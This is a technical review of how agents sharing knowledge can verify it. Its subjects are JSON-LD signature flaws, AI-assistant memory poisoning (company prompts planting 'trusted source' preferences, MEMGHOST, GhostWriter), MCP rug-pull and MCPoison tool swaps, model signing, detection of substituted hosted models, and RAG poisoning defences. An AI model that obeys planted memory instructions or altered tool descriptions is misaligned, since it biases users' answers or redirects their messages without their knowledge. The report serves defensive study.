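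When JSON-LD software expands a document, it can silently drop fields that no context defines. These fields remain in the text, but the signature does not cover them. The specification also requires conforming software to report an error instead of dropping them.

The working group removed the catch-all rule from the default context for credentials. According to a Blockcerts compliance report, conforming software must also produce an error if another context redefines a term from the standard base context.

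The working group did not agree to Looker's request that the signature cover the context. Instead, an issuer may list the files that a credential depends on, with their digests. W3C had debated requiring issuers to list every context this way, but left it optional.

The W3C working group also debated whether receivers must check the listed files, as recorded in *Verifiable Credentials Working Group F2F at TPAC, 1st day* (2024), the minutes of a September meeting. Sporny maintained that nobody had demonstrated an attack that worked against software following the current text. Others wanted the check anyway, partly because it would catch honest mistakes. Some members worried that if receivers had to check every file, an attacker could overload one by making it download a five-gigabyte video it didn't need. The group voted 16 to 0, with one neutral vote, for a narrower rule that a receiver must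 check the digest of any listed file it uses.

Looker wrote that this was better than nothing but "not a proper fix", because issuers could still leave out the digests. The group closed the issue in October 2024. W3C adopted the credentials standard in May 2025 (van der Hiel, 2025). In April 2026 it published a working draft of the next version of the signing specification, *Verifiable Credential Data Integrity 1.1* (W3C, 2026).

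These rules apply only to software that follows the credentials specifications, and developers also use JSON-LD for many other purposes. jsonld-ex, a proposed set of JSON-LD extensions for AI and machine learning, notes that the JSON-LD standard warns of malicious contexts but defines no defence against them. jsonld-ex proposes attaching an integrity value to each context.

### A similar flaw in social network software

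MATTR demonstrated its attack on a test program. In 2026, a researcher reported a closely related flaw in Fedify, a framework for building servers that exchange messages with Mastodon and other social networks. CraftedSignal (2026) describes the flaw as critical and lists all versions before 2.2.3 as affected.

Fedify checked signatures on the expanded statements but then interpreted each document according to its layout. According to the advisory, which Corgea reproduces, an attacker who had received someone else's signed message could rearrange it without invalidating the signature. Receiving servers would then treat an object inside the message as the message itself.

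The researcher also scanned Fedify's source code and could not find a step that translated verified documents into the server's own context. According to the account on Strobes, without that step an attacker could rename fields, replace almost any part of a signed message and forge a user's activity. Mastodon had fixed a similar problem a few years earlier.

A researcher found this flaw by examining the software, which is not evidence that anyone exploited it. In the W3C dispute, the editors had argued that secure software never treats an unknown context as equivalent to a known one. But they had also worried that if a company as knowledgeable as MATTR could make this mistake, extra text in a specification might not stop others from making it. The Fedify and Mastodon cases suggest that the worry was justified, though neither tests the 2024 rules directly, because both projects use an older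 signature scheme.

### Instructions planted in assistants' memories

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI assistants' memories since 2024. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying similar methods to promote themselves. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

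A planted preference changes the assistant's prior but leaves the user's later questions unaltered. When the user asks which supplier to choose, the assistant may favour a company because of an instruction the user never saw. The companies and their prompts are real, but the scenario The Decoder retells from the report is hypothetical. In it, a finance chief asks about cloud providers weeks after clicking such a button.

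The count covers attempts, whether or not an assistant stored the instruction or a user acted on a biased answer. Many attempts may fail, as they did in the laboratory, but they are easy to make. The Decoder describes free tools that add the buttons to a website or generate the links, which their makers promote as a way to appear in AI answers.

Each click affects only one person's assistant, but if many people click the same button, the same false preference can be stored in thousands of separate memories.

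Press reports from the second half of 2026 mostly describe demonstrations and warnings. In July, the Russian-language news article *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026) described MEMGHOST, an attack that used one email to plant false information in the memory of the AI assistant OpenClaw. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the information in 49% of cases. The same month, *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* (Pal, 2026) reported on GhostWriter, which researchers used to plant false memories that influenced agents' later answers and actions.

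In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page could become a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. A threat model doesn't show how often an attack would work, and the attacks in *Hidden in Memory* rarely succeeded when the later request was unrelated to the planted memory. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) was still reporting researchers' warnings.

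### Tools that change after approval

An AI agent often learns what a tool does by reading its description. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the tool's server supplies the description while the agent is running. A user may approve a tool based on one description, and the server may later send a different one. The tool keeps its name, but the agent now uses it differently, just as the same index leads to a different entry after a codebook is altered.

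Security researchers call it a rug pull when a tool's definition changes after the user has approved it. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that offered a random fact each day. The tool's description later changed to include an instruction for the agent to redirect the user's WhatsApp messages. The researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, quoted by Mello, says the earlier approval doesn't help because it "references a definition that no longer exists."

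Check Point Research demonstrated a related flaw, MCPoison, in the AI code editor Cursor. Cursor tied the user's approval to a tool server's name and did not check whether the entry's contents had changed. An attacker could get a harmless entry approved and then replace it with a malicious one, which Cursor ran without asking the user again. According to Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025 and Cursor fixed it on 29 July. Herkos, a scanning tool, can detect a description that changes after approval, but its makers acknowledge that it would have missed this swap.

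According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, MCP has no built-in way to track changed definitions or require fresh approval. PolicyLayer's review found working demonstrations of attacks but, as of April 2026, no confirmed attack on a production system with named victims. Vendors have a commercial reason to emphasise threats, so its failure to find a confirmed case deserves some weight.

Honest developers also revise their tools, so an investigator would need to know who changed a description and why.

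### How often attacks happen

One well-documented case can prove that something happens in a real system, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many systems were examined, including those where nothing was wrong. The 31 companies in Microsoft's report could be most of the businesses that offer such buttons or a small fraction of them.

The lack of confirmed victims is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many owners of MCP deployments looked for changed descriptions or would have disclosed what they found. A search of public reports therefore can't put an upper limit on how common attacks are. If inspectors instead examined 300 randomly chosen deployments and found no attacks, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% had suffered one, assuming they would have recognised it. Records of software flaws don't show whether attacks happened either.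 Cursor's flaw received a public identification number and severity scores because Check Point demonstrated it, whether or not an attacker ever used it.

Secondary reports can also misstate counts and effects. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and does not represent the OECD's official views. It refers to more than 50 companies, apparently mistaking the number of prompts for the number of companies behind them. It also says that the instructions led to biased recommendations, whereas Microsoft described only attempts to cause them. Statistics compiled from such entries would overstate both the number of companies and the proven effect.

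None of these cases involves the knowledge base of a semantic communication link, and the attacks on such links described earlier were simulated. It is unclear whether anyone has attacked a deployed link, because an operator who monitored only the channel could miss the attack.

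## Checks that both ends hold the same knowledge

Two endpoints can check for tampering by comparing their knowledge directly before they rely on it. If both can read the files, they need to exchange only a few hundred bytes to detect a difference as small as one character. The method is harder to apply to a store that changes every minute. It fails for a model on another company's servers, which users can usually test only by its answers. It also can't detect false knowledge that is identical at both ends.

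### A handshake before the first message

A hash function computes the digest of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest however large the file is. Changing one character in the file produces a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

Suppose the camera and server in Feng and colleagues' system want to confirm that they hold the same rules before the camera starts leaving out facts. They could proceed as follows:

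1. The publisher of the shared knowledge lists the digests of the ontology, the fact store, the embedding model, the tokenizer and the model weights. It adds a version number and an expiry date, then signs this list, called a manifest, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
2. The camera and the server each recompute the digests from their own files and compare them with their signed manifest.
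3. Each sends the other a new random number. The other replies with the digest of its manifest, signed together with that number, so an attacker can't reuse a reply recorded earlier.
4. If the manifests match, the camera sends shortened messages. If they differ, it either refuses to communicate or sends fuller messages.

The endpoints also need to tie each message to these versions, because one of them might install an update between messages. The sender can include its version's digest when it calculates the message's authentication tag, without transmitting the digest. The receiver calculates the tag using its own digest, and the tags match only if the versions do. This adds no bits on a link that already authenticates its messages, whereas attaching a 32-byte digest to a ten-bit codebook index would make the message more than 26 times as long.

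If an attacker has changed the server's rule so that "sitting on" implies "under", the ontology digests will differ and the camera will send in full the fact that the mug is on the desk. The server must also stop applying its own rules, or it will still conclude that the mug is under the desk. Full descriptions can be nearly eight times as long as the shortened ones, so an attacker who can't get a false rule past the handshake can still slow the link by causing a mismatch.

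The handshake relies on each endpoint reporting honestly. A compromised server could compute its digests from a clean copy of the ontology while using an altered copy to interpret messages. Detecting this requires trusted hardware that reports which files the server has loaded.

Version pinning means referring to a component by its digest instead of by a name or a label such as "latest". If the code editor Cursor had identified the tool server by digest instead of by name, it would have asked for fresh approval after the MCPoison swap. Agents can also pin documents. If each order carries the digest of the document that defines the order format, a receiver with a different version can refuse the order, or fetch the right document from any source and check its digest.

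Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since someone pinned them, not that they were correct to begin with. The publisher's signature adds evidence of who released them.

### Finding one changed entry among a million

A single digest of a whole store shows whether two copies differ, but not where. It also doesn't help a device that needs to check one entry but can't store the rest. A Merkle tree, which arranges digests in a hierarchy, solves both problems.

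For a store with four entries, A, B, C and D, the publisher hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs:

- h(AB) = hash of h(A) and h(B)
- h(CD) = hash of h(C) and h(D)
- root = hash of h(AB) and h(CD)

The publisher signs only the root. To prove that C belongs to the store, a server sends C with h(D) and h(AB). The device hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), and combines that with h(AB). If the result matches the signed root, C is genuine, because an altered C would produce a different root.

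Each additional level doubles the number of entries, so a tree with 20 levels of pairing covers 2^20, or 1,048,576. Proving that one entry belongs to the tree takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. That is a modest overhead when an agent looks up a patient's record or a supplier's bank details, but it would be excessive for a ten-bit codebook index, because the proof would be 512 times as long as the index. Endpoints that exchange such short messages should keep the whole codebook and compare roots at the start of the session.

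Two endpoints with different roots can find the difference by comparing the two hashes below the root, following the branch that doesn't match, and repeating at each level. To find one altered entry among 1,048,576, one endpoint sends at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. The endpoints can then replace that entry without transferring the whole store.

Both ends must write their entries in the same format and order, since the same triples in a different order produce a different root. Sorting the entries also makes it possible to detect deletions, because a server can then prove that an entry is absent by proving that the two entries that would surround it are adjacent. Without sorting, a dishonest server could say, without proof, that it had no such entry.

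### Signing models

Developers already sign manifests for AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a model-signing format that lists the digest of every file in a release and covers the whole list with one signature. A release can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, which are most of the components in the handshake. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and checking models.

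Sigstore ties each signature to an online identity, such as an email address, and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. IBM uses the system for its Granite models and tells users to check that the signature came from a particular IBM address.

The signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases in which developers signed some files, such as the weights, but not supporting files such as the templates that wrap a user's request. A template is part of the shared prior because it changes what the model receives. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack, but according to the paper, developers rarely do this on open model hubs, where they treat templates as code that anyone may edit.

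Two papers measured how long checking takes. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) timed signatures on small software packages, and *Modelstamp* (2026) timed SHA-256 hashing of model files.

| Operation | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Check one signature | 0.041 milliseconds | *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* |
| Check a whole package, using local records | 1–2 milliseconds | *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* |
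| Check one package against an online log | About 100–500 milliseconds | *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* |
| Compute the digest of a 10 MiB file | 32 milliseconds | *Modelstamp* |
| Compute the digest of a 1 GiB file | 3.3 seconds | *Modelstamp* |

The signature takes almost no time, but reading a large file takes much longer. At the speed *Modelstamp* measured, reading a model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each would take almost three minutes. An endpoint could run this check once when it loads the model, but not before every message. As in the W3C dispute, it must then use the copy it checked and not fetch the file again.

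*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the calculation to graphics processors, where the model will run anyway. It also notes that developers must measure and sign a model again after every transformation. For example, if a phone stores the weights with less precision to save memory, its digest will differ from the server's, even though both copies came from the same release. The publisher therefore has to sign each version separately and state which ones can communicate.

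### Old updates with valid signatures

Suppose version 7 of an ontology for a fleet of vehicles contains a dangerous error that version 8 corrects. An attacker who kept version 7 can send it to a vehicle again, and the publisher's signature on it will still be valid. The vehicle can prevent this by remembering the highest version it has installed and rejecting anything lower. A new vehicle has no such record, so it needs a trustworthy source for the current version number.

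An attacker can also block version 8, and a vehicle that never received it has no reason to reject version 7. Expiry dates limit this delay. If the publisher signs a new manifest every hour, even when nothing has changed, a vehicle can detect a problem when its manifest is more than an hour old. The attacker can then hide an update for an hour at most, as long as the vehicle's clock is right. A shorter period gives better protection, but if the publisher's server fails, every vehicle will soon stop relying on its knowledge. The Update Framework, one of the systems Nesbitt discusses, combines version numbers with expiry dates.

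The handshake helps if the attacker withholds the update from only one vehicle, because that vehicle's digest no longer matches the others'. If the attacker withholds it from two vehicles, their digests match and the handshake between them succeeds, although both still have the dangerous error. Only the expiry date would then alert them.

These checks depend on the signing key or account staying secure. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw in Sigstore that made its certificates last forever, so an attacker who stole one login token could keep signing indefinitely. With that access, an attacker could sign false knowledge as version 9, and every vehicle would accept it as an ordinary update.

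### When exact comparison is too strict or too weak

A memory that several agents write to may change every minute. If each change takes ten seconds to reach the other endpoint, the two copies differ for a sixth of the time, and a strict handshake during that time would fail. The endpoints could instead agree to use a recent snapshot. Each endpoint keeps the last few versions and states in each message which one it used. A Merkle tree makes this practical because changing one entry alters only the hashes on its path to the root, so successive versions can share everything else.

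Snapshots make the two readings agree, but both endpoints work from slightly outdated knowledge. If the latest entry matters, such as a cancelled order, the sender has to include it in the message. Agents with private memories will never hold identical stores, so they can compare only the part they mean to share.

Exact comparison can be too weak a check for neural networks, because identical weights can give different probabilities on different machines. The manifest could also list the processor type and software version, but a short test is more direct. Before they start, both endpoints encode and decode a few fixed examples and check that the results agree closely enough for the code they plan to use. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that they will agree on every later message, so a lossless link still needs a checksum for each one.

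### Keeping knowledge synchronized on semantic links

Two research groups have built update systems for semantic communication. One protects the record of each update, while the other protects its privacy.

In *A Secure and Efficient Distributed Semantic Communication System*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) put the updates on a blockchain, a ledger that many devices maintain together and cannot secretly rewrite. Small connected devices train on their own data and upload the resulting parameters to the ledger. Software on the blockchain averages them, and every device downloads the result. A device that was offline or has just joined can download the latest version the same way.

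To reduce the data sent, the system mostly updates a small knowledge base of eight vectors with 128 numbers each. In 19 rounds out of 20, it trains only the 9,216 parameters that generate the knowledge base, and in the remaining round it trains all two million parameters. On average, it updates 5.43% of its parameters per round, or about 110,000, and most of that average comes from the full updates. The average is 36% lower than for one alternative and 88% lower than for another. The system also reproduced English text more accurately than either, with a BLEU score of 0.945 compared with 0.904 and 0.907.

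These figures leave out the blockchain's overhead. Every device keeps a copy of the ledger, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure how much storage it needs or how long the devices take to agree on each new block. They also assume that attackers inside the network only spy and otherwise follow the rules. This threat model excludes a member that uploads false knowledge, which the ledger would deliver to everyone as part of the average.

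The other system addresses both privacy and poisoning. In *Synchronizing LLM-based semantic knowledge bases via secure federated fine-tuning in semantic communication* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the knowledge base is a language model that 100 clients train together without sharing their data. Model updates can still reveal private information, so the clients encrypt part of each update with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. If one client's update to a parameter is 3 and another's is 5, the server multiplies the two encrypted values to get the encrypted sum, 8, without access to the 3 or the 5.

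On four language tasks, the protected system achieved 98.4% of the performance of ordinary joint training, or 97.0% excluding the one task on which it did slightly better than joint training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that encryption made training much slower and the updates larger, but consider this acceptable because synchronization happens less often than communication. Their later *Correction* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a missing funder and changes no results.

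Encryption also makes poisoned updates harder to detect. The server accepts only the clients whose parameters are closest to the median across all clients, but it can compare only the unencrypted layers. The clients encrypt the last attention layer, which Li and colleagues chose because they consider it the most important for meaning. An attacker could therefore keep the visible layers close to the median and poison the encrypted one. Li and colleagues report no test with poisoned updates, so it is unclear how well the filter works even against an attacker who doesn't exploit the encrypted layer.

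A second defence works on the client. Each client measures the correlation between its own parameters and the average from the server, and uses that correlation as the weight of the average:

new parameters = correlation × average + (1 − correlation) × own parameters

A negative correlation counts as zero. If the correlation is 0.2, the client takes 20% from the average and keeps 80% of its own parameters. This limits the damage from a poisoned average, but it leaves the clients with different parameters, so their digests would not match. Li and colleagues don't measure how often the clients would misread each other as a result.

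### How many random probes find a change

When endpoints can't compare digests, they can ask each other questions and compare the answers. If a fraction f of the entries differs and each question tests one entry at random, then n questions find at least one difference with this probability:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The formula follows because one question misses with probability 1 − f, so n independent questions all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1% of entries differ, 300 questions all miss with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so they find a difference about 95% of the time. If one entry in a million is altered, 300 questions find it only 0.03% of the time.

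| Share of entries altered | Questions needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The first row matches the share of triples that Tahenni and colleagues corrupted in their simulated ontology. If an attacker had altered that share of only one endpoint's copy, 19 random probes would probably have revealed it. Random probes would almost never find the five texts per question that Zou and colleagues planted among 2.7 million, so they work best against attacks that alter a large share of the entries. A digest detects a change to one entry as reliably as changes to a million.

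The formula also assumes that testing an altered entry always reveals the change. If a test reveals it only half the time, the endpoints need roughly twice as many questions. They can improve their chances of catching a harmful change by asking about the entries that would do the most harm if false, such as payment details or the rule for an emergency stop. They should keep the list of these entries secret, because an attacker who knows it can alter other entries instead.

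Zeng and colleagues apply the same sampling idea to messages. An ordinary signature fails if noise changes one bit, so it doesn't suit a link that tolerates small errors. In their scheme, the sender uses a secret key to pick a random sample of the transmitted values, signs the sample, and sends it over a separate error-free link. The receiver checks whether its noisy values are close enough to the signed ones.

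For a 1,000-word text, the system built by Zeng and colleagues transmits 16,000 values. If an attacker alters 1% of them, checking a sample of about 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting a change. Sending the sample and signature adds about 330 numbers, which is consistent with the reported overhead of at most 5%. If an attacker altered only one value, the check would miss it about 98% of the time.

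The signature also covers the message's sequence number, so the receiver can reject a replay. It does not cover the version of the knowledge base, so a receiver with the wrong knowledge would accept the signature and still misread the message. Adding the knowledge base's digest to the signed data would fix this.

### Testing a model behind an interface

Users of a hosted model normally cannot access its weights, and the provider may change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

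Some resellers don't provide the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified models from the patterns in their answers. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The simplest test compares a model with its own earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different values each time, so they compared averages over many requests. In a controlled test, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

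Monitoring 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months. In one case, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in the tokenizer. Of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

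In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its text alone. They don't need token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned. They look for inputs on which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest randomness setting. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token.

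Their standard test sends five such inputs three times each. If the model is unchanged and each tie is exact, the three replies to one input agree by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand, so that result is strong evidence of a change. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

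Neither method shows why a model changed. Both need a trustworthy starting point, because a model tampered with before the first measurement will look stable afterwards.

Checking whether an endpoint serves the advertised model requires a reference copy of that model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) statistically compares a set of answers from the endpoint with a set from the reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that tries to avoid detection by substituting another model for only some requests. It also recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic, since the provider could otherwise recognise them and answer with the right model.

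Partial substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also differ. They choose different levels of randomness, add their own instructions, or store the weights with different precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested endpoints by asking them to generate random numbers and strings, which different models do with different biases. When the researchers compared providers that offered the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to genuine differences in precision and software. Such results are false alarms for somebody looking for fraud, but they also mean that two services offering the same model may not be interchangeable when both ends need identical probabilities.

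*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to tolerate honest variation. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, and counts those still very surprising. The researchers simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. On average, 200 requests would return about 20 substituted answers, so the difficulty is recognising them. *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers adapted the two earlier tests to tolerate the same variation, neither detected the substitution in the main comparisons.

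The requests for one *API-TAIL* test cost less than $0.16. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, *API-TAIL* never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. It also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model.

Cryptography may eventually offer an alternative, by letting a provider prove that a particular model produced each answer without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that does this, but it took several minutes to generate each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

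## Checks that shared knowledge is true

When two endpoints hold the same false entry, their digests match and so do their answers to each other's questions. To find the error, an operator has to compare the entry with something outside both stores, such as a record of its origin, a rule about what can be true, or a second source. The operator can do this when an entry arrives or when an endpoint is about to use it. A carefully written false entry can pass every check on arrival. Some of the checks made just before use have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only if genuine entries sufficiently outnumber false ones.

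### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance record lists who supplied an entry, when they supplied it, the document it came from, and the earlier entries it draws on. If an operator discovers that a contributor is malicious, they can use these records to find everything that contributor supplied.

The record must name the original source of an entry, which may not be the program that wrote it. If an agent saves a "fact" from a malicious email, a simple log lists the agent as the author, but an investigator needs to know about the email. Similarly, the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found send a request from the user's account, although a company wrote the text.

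Agents that act on a planted entry may write further entries with the same effect, as they did in the MemoryDojo tests. If each entry lists what the agent had read before writing it, the operator can delete the planted entry and all entries that trace back to it. This will also remove some genuine entries, because an agent that read five entries may have relied on only one.

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but an attacker can cite a genuine source and misrepresent it. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) tested such attacks on committees of ten AI agents that judged claims about the climate. Each agent gave a verdict, an explanation and a list of the evidence it had used. The attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited real evidence, but their explanations overstated the evidence or did not follow from it. One check, which compared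 the evidence that the agents cited, caught none of 200 attacks when set to reject no more than 5% of honest submissions.

An operator may also have to delete the source text, for example to comply with privacy law. A digest of the deleted text can't show whether a later summary is faithful, because any rewording changes the digest. Xu and Ounis tried keeping a rounded embedding instead. With only this embedding, an auditor could catch 21% of distorted summaries while wrongly rejecting 5% of faithful ones. A digest caught none, but the embedding is still too weak a check to rely on.

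### Quarantine and rollback

An operator can quarantine a new entry so that agents don't use it until a reviewer approves it or a second source confirms it. The delay is acceptable for a supplier's new bank details, which can wait a day, but not for a warning about a blocked road.

False alarms make quarantine a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose 1,000 entries arrive, ten of them false, and a filter catches 80% of false entries while flagging 5% of genuine ones. The filter holds back eight false entries and about 50 genuine ones, and lets two false entries through. Reviewers then have to clear roughly six genuine entries for every false one they find.

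Rollback restores an earlier version of the store after an operator discovers a false entry. If a store gains 200 genuine entries a day and the operator finds the false one after ten days, a full rollback discards about 2,000 genuine entries. With complete provenance links, the operator could remove only the false entry and the entries derived from it. Neither method reverses actions that agents have already taken, such as paying an invoice.

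A rollback also has to reach every endpoint. If it reaches only some, the endpoints will hold different versions instead of sharing the same corrupted one. Endpoints that do not accept old version numbers, to defend against replayed updates, would reject the restored version, so the publisher has to release the old contents under a new number.

### What ontology constraints can catch

Constraints let a program reject some false entries without consulting another source. Suppose a company's knowledge graph holds the triple (Northgate, paid into, account 111). The ontology says that only suppliers can be "paid into" something, that this something must be a bank account, and that each supplier has exactly one. An attacker could try three changes:

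| Attacker's change | Result |
|---|---|
| Add (Northgate, paid into, Elm Street) | Breaks a rule, because a street is not a bank account |
| Add (Northgate, paid into, account 222) | Breaks a rule, because Northgate now has two accounts |
| Replace account 111 with account 222 | Breaks no rule |

The last change does the most harm because it sends the company's next payment to the attacker. Constraints describe what kinds of facts are possible, so a false fact of the right kind satisfies them. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the false link between Manchester and England connected a city to a country, as a true link would.

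When two entries conflict, a constraint doesn't show which one is false. If the program deletes both, an attacker can remove a true entry by adding one that contradicts it. Keeping the older entry prevents this, but it also blocks genuine corrections.

The software must also use the rules as tests. Programs that use OWL, a common ontology language, treat the rules as a way to draw conclusions. Such a program may infer from the triple about Elm Street that Elm Street is a bank account, unless the ontology has a rule that nothing can be both a street and an account. If one supplier has two accounts listed, the program may infer that both names refer to the same account. A program that uses SHACL, a language designed for checking data, reports both cases as errors.

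### Comparing sources when an endpoint uses an entry

A system that retrieves several documents can check whether they agree before it answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins any two that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them. The search is practical for the 20 or fewer documents that retrieval systems usually fetch, and for larger numbers the method works on samples.

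There can be more than one largest set. In one example, an attacker has corrupted two of five documents, and the largest sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5. Only three documents are genuine, but the two sets together include four, so at least one set contains a corrupted document. *ReliabilityRAG* uses the documents' reliability ranking to help choose between the sets. This works if the ranking is sound, but Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that attackers can manipulate rankings and timestamps, so their own method relies on neither.

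### A guarantee based on counting votes

RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues, prevents a false passage from influencing how the model reads the genuine ones. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, asks the model to answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, whereas an ordinary system gives the model all the passages at once.

A multiple-choice question with one passage per group shows how the guarantee works. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker can plant one. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one, leaving nine. Of these nine, six lead the model to answer A, two lead it to answer B, and one gives no answer. A is ahead by four votes and the attacker can add only one vote for B, so A wins whatever the planted passage contains. In general, the answer is safe if

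lead among the remaining genuine passages > number of planted passages

Each further planted passage can add a false vote and push out a genuine one. With two planted passages, A's lead could fall to three, which is still enough for the guarantee to hold, but with three planted passages it could fall to two, which is too few.

Simple voting doesn't work for open questions, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG instead extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those with low counts. The model then answers again using only the remaining keywords. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers to remain, and an attacker has planted one false passage. Keywords from three or more genuine answers always remain. The attacker can decide whether a keyword from exactly two genuine answers remains, but can't keep one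 that appears in fewer. The false answer "Fuji" is therefore dropped if only the planted passage supports it.

To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of the keywords the attacker controls and record the model's worst answer. Fifteen such keywords produce 32,768 combinations. The researchers treat any question with more than 15 as unprotected.

The tests focus on small numbers of false passages, such as one in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer correctly even against an attacker who knew everything about the defence, while the ordinary system had no guaranteed answers. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

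The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It is less realistic for a store that accepts entries from many contributors. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question. If a system retrieved all five among ten passages, at most five could be genuine. An operator could limit how many passages the system takes from one contributor, but would need reliable provenance records to enforce the limit.

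Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need several facts. If one passage links a piece of malware to a technique and another links the technique to a countermeasure, a model that reads them separately can't connect the malware to the countermeasure. Reading the passages in larger groups would help, but it leaves fewer votes, and one false passage spoils its whole group's vote.

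### A guarantee about embeddings

RobustRAG runs the language model many times for each question. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing embeddings. It forms every possible subset of a chosen size from the retrieved texts and represents each subset as a vector. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. It uses the texts in the subset at the ball's centre and gives more weight to those most similar to the question.

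This method works only if more than half of the subsets contain no false text. Eight texts form 56 subsets of three. One false text leaves 35 clean subsets, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. With ten texts, the method can tolerate four false ones if each subset is a single text, two if the subsets are pairs, and one if they are groups of three.

On MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, attackers succeeded 1% of the time when 20% of the retrieved texts were false, and the system answered 71% of questions correctly. However, the mathematical guarantee limits how far the combined embedding can move, but it does not limit how much the answer can change. "The mug is on the desk" and "the mug is under the desk" may have similar embeddings but opposite consequences for a robot.

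Tan and colleagues are also inconsistent about what else the guarantee requires. They first say that it holds even when false and genuine texts lie very close together, but their later argument that the centre stays among the genuine texts assumes a gap between the two.

### Applying these checks to agent memories

Voting is less useful for an agent's memory than for a large document store, because a memory may hold only a few entries on a subject. When Dong and colleagues attacked the memories of medical and shopping agents, none of the genuine requests concerned the victim, so the attacker's entries would have won any vote.

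Copies can also distort a vote. If an agent acts on one malicious email and saves three notes about it, a simple count treats the notes as three sources. The system should count all entries that come from the same email as one vote. It should also count the answers of several agents as one vote if the agents read the same shared memory.

Keeping a separate memory for each user would stop one user from planting entries that affect another. But the agent could then no longer learn from other users, and an attacker could still reach a user's memory through emails or web pages that the user opens.

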